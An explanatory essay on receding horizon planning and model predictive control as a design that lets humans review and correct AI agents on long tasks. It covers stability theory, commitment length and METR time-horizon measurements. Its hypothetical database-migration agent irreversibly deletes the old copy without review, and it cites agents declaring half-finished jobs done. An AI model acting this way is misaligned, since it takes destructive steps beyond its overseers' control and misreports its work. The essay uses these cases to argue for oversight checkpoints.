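# Receding horizon planning as a design for AI agents that humans can oversee

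## What is receding horizon planning?

Receding horizon planning is a way of deciding what to do over a long task. An agent plans over a window of future steps, carries out only the first part of that plan, observes what happened, and plans again from the new situation. The window moves forward with the agent, so its far edge stays ahead, like a horizon. Engineers usually call the method model predictive control, and they use it to run chemical plants, oil refineries and power electronics. People who work on AI safety have a further reason to study it, because an AI agent might be easier to supervise if it committed only to its next few steps. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, and today it is usually a language model with access to software tools.

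The mathematics behind receding horizon planning predates the name and goes back to the 1960s, when control theorists were working out how to find the best sequence of actions over a finite period. In 1963 Propoi published an article on using linear programming to design controllers that act at regular intervals. *Analysis and tuning of a three-term DMC* (2023), which studies one industrial version of the method, cites that article and two later ones that brought the idea to industry, by Richalet and co-authors on "model predictive heuristic control" (1978) and by Cutler and Ramaker on "dynamic matrix control" (1980). The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also dates the method to the 1970s, when it emerged mainly among chemical engineers. It suited chemical plants because their temperatures and flows change slowly, which gave the computers of the day enough time to work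 out a new plan between measurements. Plants also have hard limits on things like pressure, and a controller can stay within them more easily if it predicts when the plant will approach them.

### The loop

A round begins with a measurement of the current state. The agent then uses a model, meaning any way of predicting what an action will lead to, to search for the best sequence of N actions. It carries out the first m of them, drops the rest or keeps them as a draft, and measures again. In the notation of control theory, the agent picks actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ to minimise

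$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k) + V(x_N), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $x_0$ is the state it has just measured, $f$ is its model, and $c$ is the cost of each step. The last term, $V$, is a terminal condition: a cost on the final state of the window that stands in for everything after it.

In the textbook version m is 1, so the agent replans after every action, which takes a lot of computation. On a task of 100 steps with N set to 10, the agent makes 100 plans and works out roughly 1,000 actions to use 100. With m at 5 it makes only 20 plans, but the fifth action in each batch is based on an observation that is four steps old.

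An agent runs open loop when it acts without using new observations, and closed loop when each new observation can change what it does next. Receding horizon planning combines the two, since each plan is open loop but the agent closes the loop by repeatedly replanning from new observations. For example, a heater can add at most one unit of heat a minute to a room at 15 degrees, and the target is 20. The agent's model predicts that each unit will warm the room by one degree, but a window is ajar and the true figure is 0.8. An open-loop agent plans five minutes of full heat, carries out the plan and stops at 19 degrees. A closed-loop agent with the same wrong model reads 19 degrees after five minutes, adds another full unit, reads 19.8, adds a fifth of a unit, and ends up at 19.96.

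In that example, the agent got close to the target because it kept measuring, even though nobody fixed its model. The model error (the gap between what the agent predicts and what happens) was as large per unit of heat at the end as at the start. This is an easy case, because a heater that falls short can always add more heat, while many mistakes in ordinary office work can't be fixed by trying again.

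### A database to move

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer database to a new system over two weeks. On the first Monday, the agent's plan is less detailed for later dates. For today, it lists specific commands: export the customer table, load it into a test copy, and compare the row counts on both sides. For the rest of this week, it lists stages, such as copying the order history, checking it, and running the two systems side by side. For next week, it lists only goals: every application should read from the new database, no record should be missing, and the old copy should be gone.

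By Tuesday morning the agent might have learned that the oldest records store the day and month in the opposite order from the others. It then writes Tuesday's commands to account for this, adds a conversion stage to the week's plan, and leaves next week's goals unchanged. If it had written both weeks' commands on Monday, many would now be wrong.

Deleting the old copy is unlike everything else in this plan. As long as the old copy exists and stays up to date, the company can switch back to it and lose little more than time. After the deletion it can't. This is an irreversible step, an action whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost. It already appears in Monday's plan as one of next week's goals, so a manager has days to notice it and to ask what the agent will verify first. The manager might also insist on a checkpoint just before it, meaning a point at which the agent stops, or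 at which a person can stop it, for review and correction. (How many checkpoints an agent needs, and where, is a separate problem.)

### Look-ahead, commitment and detail

The database agent's "planning horizon", a term often treated as one number, covers at least three settings that its designer can change independently. The look-ahead, N in the formula, is how far into the future the agent considers when it plans, which here is two weeks. The commitment length, m, is how much it carries out before it plans again, which here is one day. The third setting is the level of detail for each distance, which here runs from commands through stages to goals.

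If the commitment were two weeks long, the discovery about dates would change nothing until the job was over. If the look-ahead were only a day, the agent would still replan every morning, but Monday's plan wouldn't show that a deletion was coming. The agent could also plan in too much detail, writing out every command for both weeks while still committing only to Monday's. It would then throw away much of that work, and the manager would have to read hundreds of lines instead of a page. A coarse plan, which describes the distant future as stages or goals rather than individual actions, takes less work to make and is easier to read, but it may not be good enough to guide the agent.

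The literature on language model agents doesn't always distinguish these settings. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), which compares agents that answer queries by calling software tools, defines planning horizon as the number of steps an agent plans before execution. That definition works for the paper's agents because they all set out to execute what they have planned. It doesn't account for the case of interest here, such as an agent that plans forty steps and carries out two.

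The commitment length can also vary. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025), a language model lists sub-goals in order over a future window, such as walking to an object, picking it up and putting it down. The agent follows this list until a staleness score, which measures how far the situation has drifted since the model made the plan, reaches a threshold. The agent then discards the list and asks for a new one. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) instead bases commitment on what the agent knows. Its "conservative" agents plan only as far as the facts they have observed will support, while its "aggressive" agents write out the remaining plan to the goal. A conservative database agent would write no commands for a table it hadn't yet opened. However, the conservative rule shortens the look-ahead as well as the commitment, so the agent would also need a coarse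 longer-term plan for people to foresee a deletion next week.

### The alternatives

Full-horizon planning means writing the whole detailed plan before acting, and replanning only when something fails. Planning once saves computation, and a reviewer can in principle read everything before anything happens. But some errors don't register as failures. If a conversion turns the third of April into the fourth of March in ten thousand customer records without crashing, the agent won't replan and will continue down its list towards the deletion.

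Step-by-step planning is at the other end, with the agent choosing one action at a time after each observation. The best-known method for language models is ReAct. As *ReAcTree* (2025) formalises it, the model receives the goal and the record of all earlier observations and actions, then produces either an action, which brings back a new observation, or a written thought, which doesn't. The thoughts can contain a plan, so a ReAct agent may well look ahead, but the method doesn't require it to.

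An agent that doesn't look ahead is greedy, meaning it takes whichever action scores best at the current step. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested such agents on CWQ and WebQSP, two sets of questions whose answers are found by following links through a database of facts. As the number of links grew, the accuracy of greedy agents dropped quickly. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths going at once, also lost accuracy quickly. Agents with explicit look-ahead lost accuracy more slowly. The paper also measured how often an agent's first choice was a trap, an option that looked good locally but led the wrong way. It examined whether greedy choice can work over a long task even when the agent has full information about its state and about what each action leads to, so missing information is unlikely to explain the failures.

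Although database work is very different from question answering, it's easy to imagine a greedy agent failing at it in the same way. When the disk fills up on Wednesday, the agent deletes the old copy because that best solves the immediate problem. It observes after every action, so it is as closed-loop as an agent can be, but the observations don't help because the harm from the deletion only shows up later.

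### Why the question matters now

For most of its history, the method has been used to control physical equipment. It is worth considering for AI agents because they can now do long jobs. The usual measure of how long comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically need for the tasks an AI model completes with 50% success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to attempt its tasks, and uses their times to estimate how long each task takes a human. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the chance of success against human time, and finds the time at which the curve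 crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

(The word "horizon" is doing a lot of work in this field. METR's is in human hours and describes a model. When Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, speak of a task's horizon, they mean the number of sequential decisions the task requires. Neither is the look-ahead of a planner.)

In March 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models. Faisal's news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the database move would take one engineer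 two working weeks, models would reach that length after about one more doubling on the current trend.

Nobody planning supervision should lean on the exact lengths.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to a bit over four months of progress at the current pace. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. The tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

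A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a job that would take a person a working week might take an agent a day or less. This speed may matter more for supervision than the time horizon itself, because a manager who checks in every evening could find that the agent has already finished the migration, including the deletion.

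A 50% success rate is a low bar for anything a company cares about. The failures also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its own horizon, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues describe agents on long jobs losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, or drifting away from the goal. Someone who read the plan each morning would at least have a chance of catching these mistakes.

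Chen and colleagues also separate the agent, which chooses the actions, from the harness, the software around it that runs the tools and the control loop. The harness can enforce a short commitment length. If it releases only Monday's commands, the company doesn't have to rely on the model to stop after them.

### The proposal

The proposal, then, is that AI agents on long tasks should plan the near term in detail, keep the distant plan coarse and revisable, and let humans review and correct them at the joins. It stands or falls on three claims:

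- **Little performance is lost.** The database agent should finish the move about as well, and about as fast, as one that planned everything on Monday or ran on without pausing. At a minimum it needs what control theorists call stability: an agent that keeps replanning must approach its goal and stay near it.
- **Errors stay contained.** A wrong guess about date formats should cost a day's work, and later plans should correct it instead of building on it.
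- **Humans can correct the agent in time.** The manager has to see the relevant part of the plan, recognise what is wrong with it, and get the agent to change course before the old copy is gone.

The claims about performance and error could both hold for an agent that still deletes the old copy at three in the morning, following a plan that nobody had read. Control engineers have studied performance and error for decades, but they have had much less reason to study human oversight, since a refinery controller that replans every minute doesn't depend on anyone reading its plans.

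## Does an agent that keeps replanning reach its goal?

An agent that keeps replanning does not always reach its goal, even if its model is perfect and each plan is the best one available over its window. Suppose a fault in a company's nightly data import causes an hour of clean-up work every day. An agent can repair the import in five hours, and the clean-up stops from the next day on. If the agent looks five days ahead, leaving the fault alone takes 5 hours of work over the window, while repairing it today takes 6, because today's clean-up still has to happen. The agent leaves the fault alone, carries out the first day of that plan and plans again. The next morning it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it puts off the repair again. After a hundred days it has spent 100 hours on clean-up, and the total keeps growing for as long as the import runs. Repairing the import on the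 first day would have taken 6 hours in all, including that day's clean-up.

An agent that looks ten days ahead compares 10 hours without the repair to 6 hours with it, so it chooses the repair. It makes the repair immediately because each day of delay adds an hour. The look-ahead in this example must be at least seven days, since at six days the two plans take the same number of hours.

The five-day agent observes accurately and replans daily, but replanning doesn't help here because it corrects for surprises and there are none. Most of the benefit of a repair comes after the planning window ends, and this remains true each time the window moves forward.

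### When waiting is free

Suppose instead that the fault causes no daily work, but every plan must include the repair by the last day of its window. The repair takes five hours whether the agent does it today or on day five. If the agent breaks ties in favour of later days, or gives later hours slightly less weight, it schedules the repair for day five, does nothing on day one and then plans again with the deadline a day later. The repair would never happen, even though a manager who read the plan each morning would see it there every time.

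An agent that keeps replanning can keep approaching its goal without arriving. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) call this "horizon-reset procrastination" in *LePlanner*, which studies agents that learn from images to predict the effects of their actions and then plan a route to a goal image. Such planners often aim to be at the goal when the plan ends, and every replan resets that deadline. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a standard search-based planner succeeded 34% of the time when it replanned after each group of actions, and 90% of the time when it carried out all five groups in its plan before replanning. Repeated postponement could explain this difference, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

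Their remedy is to train the planner to arrive at a particular time within the window and then stay at the goal. The resulting planner succeeded 94% of the time on PushT when it replanned after every group and 88% when it replanned after five. (It differs from the search-based planner in other ways too, so the new objective may not deserve all the credit.)

Another remedy is a fixed deadline. In *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026), the controller must enter certain regions and remain there during set periods. It plans either N steps ahead or up to a fixed final time, whichever is shorter. As the final time approaches, the planning window shrinks, leaving less room for delay.

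Even when waiting adds to the cost, sometimes no look-ahead is long enough to make the agent move from every starting position. For example, a car standing slightly to one side of its parking space can't slide sideways, so it has to turn, drive and turn back. Engineers commonly use a quadratic cost, which adds up the squares of distances, angles and control effort. If the car is off by a small distance ε, standing still adds about ε² per unit of time. The manoeuvre needs a turn and a drive whose product is roughly ε, so the sum of their squares is of the order of ε, which is far larger than ε² when ε is small. For any look-ahead T, the car stays put if ε is small enough that Tε² is less than the cost of moving.

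*Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) defines the general failure as one where, for any look-ahead, there is some starting position from which the only optimal plan is to do nothing. The remedy is to change the cost function. According to *Model Predictive Control, Cost Controllability, and Homogeneity* (2019), a wheeled robot that fails with a quadratic cost function does reach its target with one designed around the way it moves, if the look-ahead is long enough.

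### Why a falling cost means the agent arrives

To prove stability, control theorists follow a single number, the cost of the best plan over the window. Call it $J_N(x)$ for an agent in state $x$ with look-ahead N. Suppose that after every step this number has fallen by at least a fraction α of what the agent just spent:

$$J_N(x_k) - J_N(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ \alpha\, c(x_k,u_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

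When we add up these inequalities over the whole run, everything on the left cancels except the first and last values of $J_N$, and the last can't be negative. So α times the total cost is at most $J_N(x_0)$, no matter how long the agent runs. The total is finite over endlessly many steps, so the cost per step must shrink towards zero. If every state away from the goal has a positive cost, the agent must therefore approach the goal. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) proves the cost bound with a short argument of this kind. A quantity that falls as $J_N$ does here is called a Lyapunov function. If $J_N$ is small close to the goal, the agent also stays near the goal after arriving, because $J_N$ would have to rise for the agent to wander off.

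The same sum also limits how far the agent's total cost can exceed the optimum. Without a terminal condition, the best N-step plan costs at most $J_\infty$, the cost of the best plan for the unlimited future, because it leaves out all later costs. The agent's total cost is therefore at most $J_\infty/\alpha$. Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2012) point out in *Predictive Control Algorithms* that when α is 0.5, the total cost is at most double the optimum.

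For the five-day agent with the broken import, $J_5$ is 5 hours every morning. The agent spends an hour each day but $J_5$ doesn't fall, so no positive α satisfies the inequality. The ten-day agent's best cost falls from 6 hours to 0 after it spends 6 hours, so α is 1. The agent for which waiting is free spends nothing, and its best cost doesn't fall. Both sides of the inequality are zero, so it holds, but the agent never reaches the goal. The proof doesn't cover this agent because its cost function assigns no cost to being away from the goal.

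### Terminal conditions

One standard way to make the cost of the agent's best plan fall from step to step is to add a terminal condition. In its simplest form, this requires every plan to end at the goal. After one step, the agent can still follow the rest of its old plan and then stay at the goal for one more step, which adds no cost. This extended plan costs as much as the old plan minus the step just taken. The new best plan can't be worse, so the best cost falls by at least the cost of that step.

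A terminal cost is less restrictive. It lets the plan end anywhere but adds a cost for the work still to do. Suppose an unrepaired import will take 6 hours to fix, whenever the agent does it. If the agent adds 6 hours to any plan that leaves the fault in place, looking ahead one day is enough, because waiting now totals 7 hours and repairing totals 6. The proof requires that some action at the end of the window lower the terminal cost by at least as much as the action itself costs. A terminal cost also affects what the agent is aiming at, which matters for safety and is discussed later.

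Someone has to construct this term in advance, which is the hard part for most systems. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) describe the design as often challenging and warn that simplifying assumptions tend to make it too conservative. A strict terminal requirement also limits where the agent can start. If every plan had to end with the whole database moved, an agent that looked one day ahead would have no valid plan on the first Monday. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* avoids this problem by letting a plan end before the task is complete, as long as a certificate at the end of the plan covers the remaining obligations.

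Perez and colleagues avoid designing the terminal cost by hand. Their planner adds extra steps to the end of the window and multiplies the cost of those steps by a weight λ, so the weighted steps serve as the terminal cost. With the broken import, doubling the weight on the last three of five days raises the cost of never repairing from 5 to 8, and the agent repairs at once. Perez and colleagues prove that the set of starting states with guaranteed stability grows with λ. For a large enough λ, it includes every state from which the agent can get close to the goal within the unweighted part of the window.

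However, too large a weight on the last step can undo a guarantee that holds without it. This happens in one case in *Analysis of unconstrained nonlinear MPC schemes with time varying control horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2010), where committing to more steps of each plan before replanning restores the guarantee.

### Looking far enough ahead

Grüne and colleagues mainly study agents with no terminal condition at all, and ask how long their look-ahead must be. The answer depends on how quickly a competent agent could bring the cost down. Let $c^*(x_0)$ be the lowest possible cost of a single step from the current state. They assume that from every state there is some sequence of actions whose cost at step n is at most

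$$C\,\sigma^n\, c^*(x_0), \qquad C \ge 1,\quad 0<\sigma<1.$$

Here σ is the rate at which the cost can decay. With σ at 0.8, the cost can fall by a fifth at each step. C is the overshoot, which allows the cost to rise before it falls. This sequence has to exist, but the agent doesn't have to know it.

They then look for the worst behaviour that this assumption permits. Since each plan is optimal, the remainder of the plan from any point costs no more than the assumption allows from there. Among all sequences of costs that satisfy these limits, they find the one for which $J_N$ falls least in proportion to the cost the agent has incurred. This is a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimisation problem, and its solution gives a formula for α in terms of N, m and the decay assumption. If α is positive, the agent is stable and its total cost is at most 1/α times the optimum. For any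 fixed commitment length, α approaches 1 as the look-ahead grows.

The formula is simplest when C is 1, so that the agent never has to make things worse before they get better. Then

$$\alpha = 1 - \sigma^N.$$

With σ at 0.8 and a look-ahead of 5, α is about 0.67 and the agent's total penalty is at most 1.49 times the optimum. With a look-ahead of 10, α is about 0.89 and the limit drops to 1.12 times. Since α is always positive here, even a very short look-ahead gives stability, and a longer one only lowers the limit on the penalty.

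The broken import is different, because the repair raises the day's work from 1 hour to 6. That jump matters more than how slowly the work falls afterwards. Grüne and colleagues show that a given look-ahead is enough for any decay rate if the overshoot is small enough. With a large overshoot, a short look-ahead may not be enough, however fast the decay. In the import example, the clean-up work disappears the day after the repair, but the agent that looks five days ahead still never makes the repair. So the tasks to worry about are those that need extra work up front, like writing tests before changing code or cleaning data before moving it.

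A second measure, γ, captures this. It is an upper limit on the cost of finishing from any state, as a multiple of the cheapest possible cost of the current step. In the import example it is 6, because finishing costs 6 hours and the cheapest thing to do today costs 1. For tasks the agent can finish in a single step at this price, and with a commitment length of 1, the formula becomes

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma-1)^N}{\gamma^{N-1}-(\gamma-1)^{N-1}}.$$

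With γ at 6, a look-ahead of 10 gives an α of about −0.20, which guarantees nothing. A look-ahead of 11 gives about 0.04, which guarantees that the agent is stable but only that it stays within 27 times the optimum. At 20, the limit is about 1.19 times. The import agent in fact behaves perfectly with a look-ahead of seven days or more. The formula requires a longer one because it has to cover the worst task with the same γ. Grüne and colleagues note that, for agents that replan after every step, the condition can't be improved without knowing more about the task, because when α is negative, the agent fails on some system that satisfies the assumption.

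### Committing to more steps

With a perfect model, the guarantee does not weaken if the agent carries out more than one step of each plan before replanning. Grüne and colleagues prove that under the $C\sigma^n$ assumption, α rises as the commitment length grows from 1 to half the look-ahead N, then falls back symmetrically, so committing to m steps gives the same α as committing to N − m. An agent that is provably stable when it replans after every step is therefore also provably stable at every longer commitment, up to N − 1 steps. When C is 1, α is the same for every commitment length.

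The effect on the required look-ahead can be large. For γ at 10 and a commitment of one step, the condition is

$$N \ \ge\ 2 + \frac{\ln 9}{\ln 10 - \ln 9} \approx 22.85,$$

so the agent needs to look 23 steps ahead. If it carries out half of each plan, the condition for even N is $N \ge 2\ln 2/(\ln 10 - \ln 9) \approx 13.16$, and a look-ahead of 14 is enough. (Odd values need at least 15.) The same formulas give the other rows here:

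| γ | Look-ahead needed when m = 1 | Look-ahead needed when m = N/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 23 | 14 |
| 20 | 60 | 28 |

For large γ, the required plan length grows like γ ln γ if the agent replans at every step, and like 1.39γ if it carries out half the plan before replanning. *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon* (Grüne, Pannek and colleagues, 2012) extends these figures to any task where γ limits the cost of the best plan, including tasks that take many steps to finish.

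Postponement may explain why this happens. An agent that replans after every step can put off the hard part each time, while one that commits to half its plan has to carry out some of what it intended. Committing to nearly the whole plan causes a different problem, because the agent chose the last few actions while looking hardly any further ahead.

The theorem was motivated by networks where a message from the controller to the machine may get lost, not by a wish to defend long commitments for their own sake. The controller can send a whole sequence of actions each time, and the machine works through it until the next message arrives. By the theorem, the system keeps its guarantee even if a message is occasionally lost.

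Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of an electrical generator. With a commitment of 0.05 time units, guaranteeing stability required a look-ahead of 2.6. When the controller carried out half of each plan, a look-ahead of 1.25 was enough. They also proved that if the look-ahead stays fixed and the commitment shrinks towards zero, α goes to minus infinity, so this method can never guarantee stability for an agent that replans continuously.

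This reflects the limits of the proof more than the behavior of the generator. When Braun and colleagues computed α from the predicted path out of each starting state on their grid, instead of from the general formula, a look-ahead of 0.45 passed with the short commitment. Pannek and Worthmann give a simpler example with two state variables and a look-ahead of three steps. From some starting points the best cost rises after one step, so the one-step proof fails, but the cost always falls over two steps. The agent that replans at every step still heads for the goal, which they prove with a more careful argument.

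Longer commitments aren't always better. Grüne and colleagues construct decay patterns, outside the $C\sigma^n$ family, in which α doesn't rise steadily towards the middle of the range of commitment lengths. In their simulation of a rotating arm on a platform, the actual cost rose with the commitment length. Replanning can help even when every prediction was right, because it moves the end of the planning window forward and lets the agent take account of things it couldn't see before.

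Still, stability gives no reason to prefer short commitments when the model is perfect. Two other possible reasons for replanning frequently are model error and oversight. Grüne and colleagues warn that a long stretch without observations can be harmful, even to stability, if the model is inaccurate or something disturbs the system. Pannek and Worthmann recommend closing the loop as often as possible for the same reason. These papers don't consider oversight.

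An agent that replans every day so that its manager can correct it may therefore need to look further ahead than one that replans weekly, or it may need a good terminal condition. The manager can partly avoid this by separating review from replanning. The agent can stop every evening and show its plan without drawing up a new one in the morning. Pannek and Worthmann's controller does something similar. It computes a new plan at every step but switches to it only if the decrease in the cost function that the old plan predicted will still happen.

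### From routing networks to office work

Researchers are still extending guarantees of this kind, one class of system at a time. In *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026), Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues derived one for moving goods through a network to a destination, with limits on how much each point can store and each link can carry. They first construct a simple routing rule that respects all the limits, though the planner itself never uses it. The rule's cost is easy to calculate, and they get γ from it because the best plan can't cost more.

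In Schurig and colleagues' example, which has five storage points, γ is 6.4 and the guarantee requires a look-ahead of at least 12. They chose 16, which gives an α of 0.54, meaning the cost is at most about 1.85 times the optimum. In simulation, the planner's total cost was 56.5, against 112 for the simple rule, partly because the planner sent goods around a bottleneck that the rule sent everything through. They call their look-ahead bound conservative and say that explicit bounds like it generally aren't available for broader classes of system. Even though their network has linear dynamics that the planner knows exactly, deriving the bound required the network's special structure.

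Parts of the method would apply to an AI agent if someone knew a slow but dependable way to finish the job. For a database move, that might be copying the tables one at a time by hand. The cost of doing it that way would give a rough γ, which would roughly indicate how far ahead the agent should look. But several of the assumptions behind the guarantee itself don't hold for an open-ended task.

The proofs require a cost function that the agent can calculate and that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Nobody has such a function for "move the database" or "improve the onboarding process". An agent moving a database could easily measure the share of records not yet copied, but that cost could reach zero with thousands of dates wrong, and the agent would stop before reaching the goal. The proofs also require the goal to stay fixed, whereas people in an office change what they want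 halfway through a task.

The assumption about decay has to hold from every state the agent might reach, and irreversible steps break it. Once the agent has deleted the old copy while records are missing from the new one, no sequence of actions brings the cost back to zero, so no finite γ exists. Control theorists deal with this by restricting the agent to a set of states it can always stay within. Pannek and Worthmann say such a set is hard to compute, and Perez and colleagues say the property is very hard to ensure, even though both work with systems described by known equations. An office agent would at least need states in which it can safely wait.

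The theory also assumes that the agent finds the best plan over its window every time. A language model proposes a plan that looks reasonable, and its next one may be worse. Under a terminal condition this is partly fixable, because the argument holds as long as each new plan is no worse than what remains of the old one. The agent could therefore keep the old plan until it finds a better one, but it has no cost function with which to compare them reliably. All the results in this section also assume that the agent's predictions come true, and they often won't when it works with unfamiliar software.

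A falling cost might still serve as a test of progress, though not as a proof that the agent will reach its goal. Pannek and Worthmann check their inequality while the controller is running, and they allow the best cost to rise for a while as long as total progress stays ahead of the total cost incurred. The software around an AI agent could keep a similar record by noting, at each replan, the estimated work remaining and the work done since the last estimate. The discovery about date formats would raise the estimate for a day, which needn't alarm anyone, but an estimate that was still five hours every morning for a month should cause concern. The test is only as good as the estimates, which would usually come from the agent itself. The record would also have to count elapsed time, because otherwise an agent could pass the test by waiting, which adds no work.

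## How coarse can the distant plan be?

A stability guarantee may require an agent to look 23 steps ahead, but the agent doesn't have to plan step 23 as carefully as step 1. It will replan before it gets there, so a mistake about a distant step does harm now only if it changes the agent's present action. In many systems, an error about something k steps away changes the best present action by an amount that shrinks exponentially as k grows, a property control theorists call exponential decay of sensitivity.

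### A worked example

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which the agent wants to keep at zero. At each step the agent adds u and an outside disturbance adds p, so that

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + p_k, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_k^2 + u_k^2.$$

The objective penalizes the agent for being away from zero and for acting. The agent has a forecast of every disturbance, and we want to know how much the forecast for step k should affect what the agent does now.

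Leave the disturbances out at first. The lowest total cost from state x then has the form $Px^2$ for some number P. If the agent takes action u now and acts optimally afterwards, it pays $x^2 + u^2 + P(x+u)^2$. This is smallest at $u = -Px/(1+P)$. Substituting that back in gives $P = 1 + P/(1+P)$, so $P^2 = P + 1$ and P is about 1.618. The best action is therefore −0.618x, which leaves 0.382 of the deviation for the next step. A slightly longer version of the same calculation, with the disturbances put back in, gives

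$$u_0 = -0.618\,\left(x_0 + p_0 + 0.382\,p_1 + 0.382^2\,p_2 + \dots\right).$$

A disturbance of size 1 at step k thus changes the first action by 0.618 × 0.382^k. The change is 0.618 for a disturbance now, about 0.005 for one five steps away, and about 0.00004 for one ten steps away. Even if the forecasts were wrong by 1 in the same direction at every step from k = 5 onwards, the first action would be off by only 0.008.

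The agent could prepare for a disturbance at step 10 by moving in the opposite direction now, but it would then be penalized for being away from zero until the disturbance came. It gets a lower total penalty by preparing shortly beforehand and correcting what remains shortly afterwards.

How quickly the influence fades depends on the system. If the penalty for acting is 100u² instead of u², the agent corrects only about a tenth of any deviation at each step, so it has to start preparing much earlier. The factor rises from 0.382 to 0.905, and a disturbance has to be about 46 steps away before its influence falls to 1% of what it would be at step 0, compared with about five steps in the original example. An agent that commits to five steps at a time also needs a detailed plan about four steps longer for the same accuracy, because it takes its fifth action four steps closer to the coarse part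 of the plan.

### When the decay holds

The general result has the same shape as the example. If two sets of forecasts differ by $\delta_j$ at step j, the best first actions differ by at most

$$\sum_{j} \Upsilon \rho^{\,j}\, \delta_j, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where Υ and ρ depend on the system but not on the length of the plan.

*Controllability and Observability Imply Exponential Decay of Sensitivity in Dynamic Optimization* (Shin and Zavala, 2021) proves this under two main conditions. Controllability means that the agent can steer the system in any direction within a limited number of steps and without enormous effort. Observability here means that any drift away from the plan shows up in the cost within a limited number of steps. The same limits must hold however long the plan is. An earlier proof, in *Exponential Decay in the Sensitivity Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamic Programming* (Na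 and Anitescu, 2019), uses controllability and a condition on the curvature of the cost. Roughly, every possible departure from the best plan must raise the cost by at least a fixed multiple of the square of the departure's size.

Shin and Zavala also tested these conditions on a simulated four-rotor drone. They planned a flight, changed the data at one step, and planned again. With both conditions roughly in place, the new plans differed from the old one near the changed step and rejoined it further away. When they removed these conditions by disabling one of the rotation controls and dropping three of the nine state variables from the cost, the differences no longer died out.

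Their proof treats the plan as a chain in which each step directly affects only its neighbours, so influence fades with distance along the chain. The plan no longer has this structure if one variable appears in every step, because any two steps are then at most two links apart, through that variable. The new database's date format is one such variable. Every stage of the migration uses it, so a fact about the last stage can bear directly on the first.

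A result about a plan's first action matters for the whole task because every action the agent takes was once the first in a plan. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) measures the error in each action by comparing it with the one that a planner with perfect foresight would choose from the same state. Small errors keep the agent close to the best path, which in turn keeps later errors small. The paper uses this to bound how far the whole run falls short of the best possible one. Experiments in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) are consistent with this. The error in each action shrank as the look-ahead grew, but levelled off above zero when the predictions were wrong.

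The decay can also apply to the terminal condition. Huang and Song (2026), in *Horizon-Uniform Sensitivity and Decay of Terminal Reward Perturbations in Discrete-Time Pontryagin Systems*, prove that changing the reward at the end of the window alters the first action by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the window's length. A crude terminal condition might therefore be enough if the window is long. But their result holds only near a steady operating point, a condition that fits a refinery better than a two-week project that ends with a deletion.

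### Thinning out the plan

If distant errors matter less, the agent can save computation by planning distant steps more coarsely. Shin and Zavala (2020), in *Diffusing-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, did this with a time grid that gets exponentially sparser further into the future. They proved that grouping several steps together affects the solution in the same way as changing the forecasts for those steps, so grouping distant steps has little effect on the first action.

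They tested the grid in simulation on a plant that heats and cools a university campus. The plant stores hot and chilled water in tanks, so it can heat and chill the water when electricity is cheap. At full resolution, the controller planned a week ahead in one-minute steps, which meant 10,080 steps and 191,506 variables. The thinned grid had 101 points and 1,905 variables. With these numbers, their formula keeps every one-minute step for roughly the first 40 minutes, then widens the gaps by about 10% from one point to the next, until the last point covers nearly 15 hours.

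Over a simulated month, total computing time fell from hours to two minutes, and the plant's costs rose by 3% on average across ten sequences of historical data. Two other grids with the same number of points raised costs far more. One spaced the points evenly, about 100 minutes apart, and raised costs by 350%. The other kept the first 100 minutes in full detail and treated the rest of the week as a single block, which raised costs by 130%. This second grid had more near-term detail than the thinned grid and still performed much worse, so the distant plan needs some detail too.

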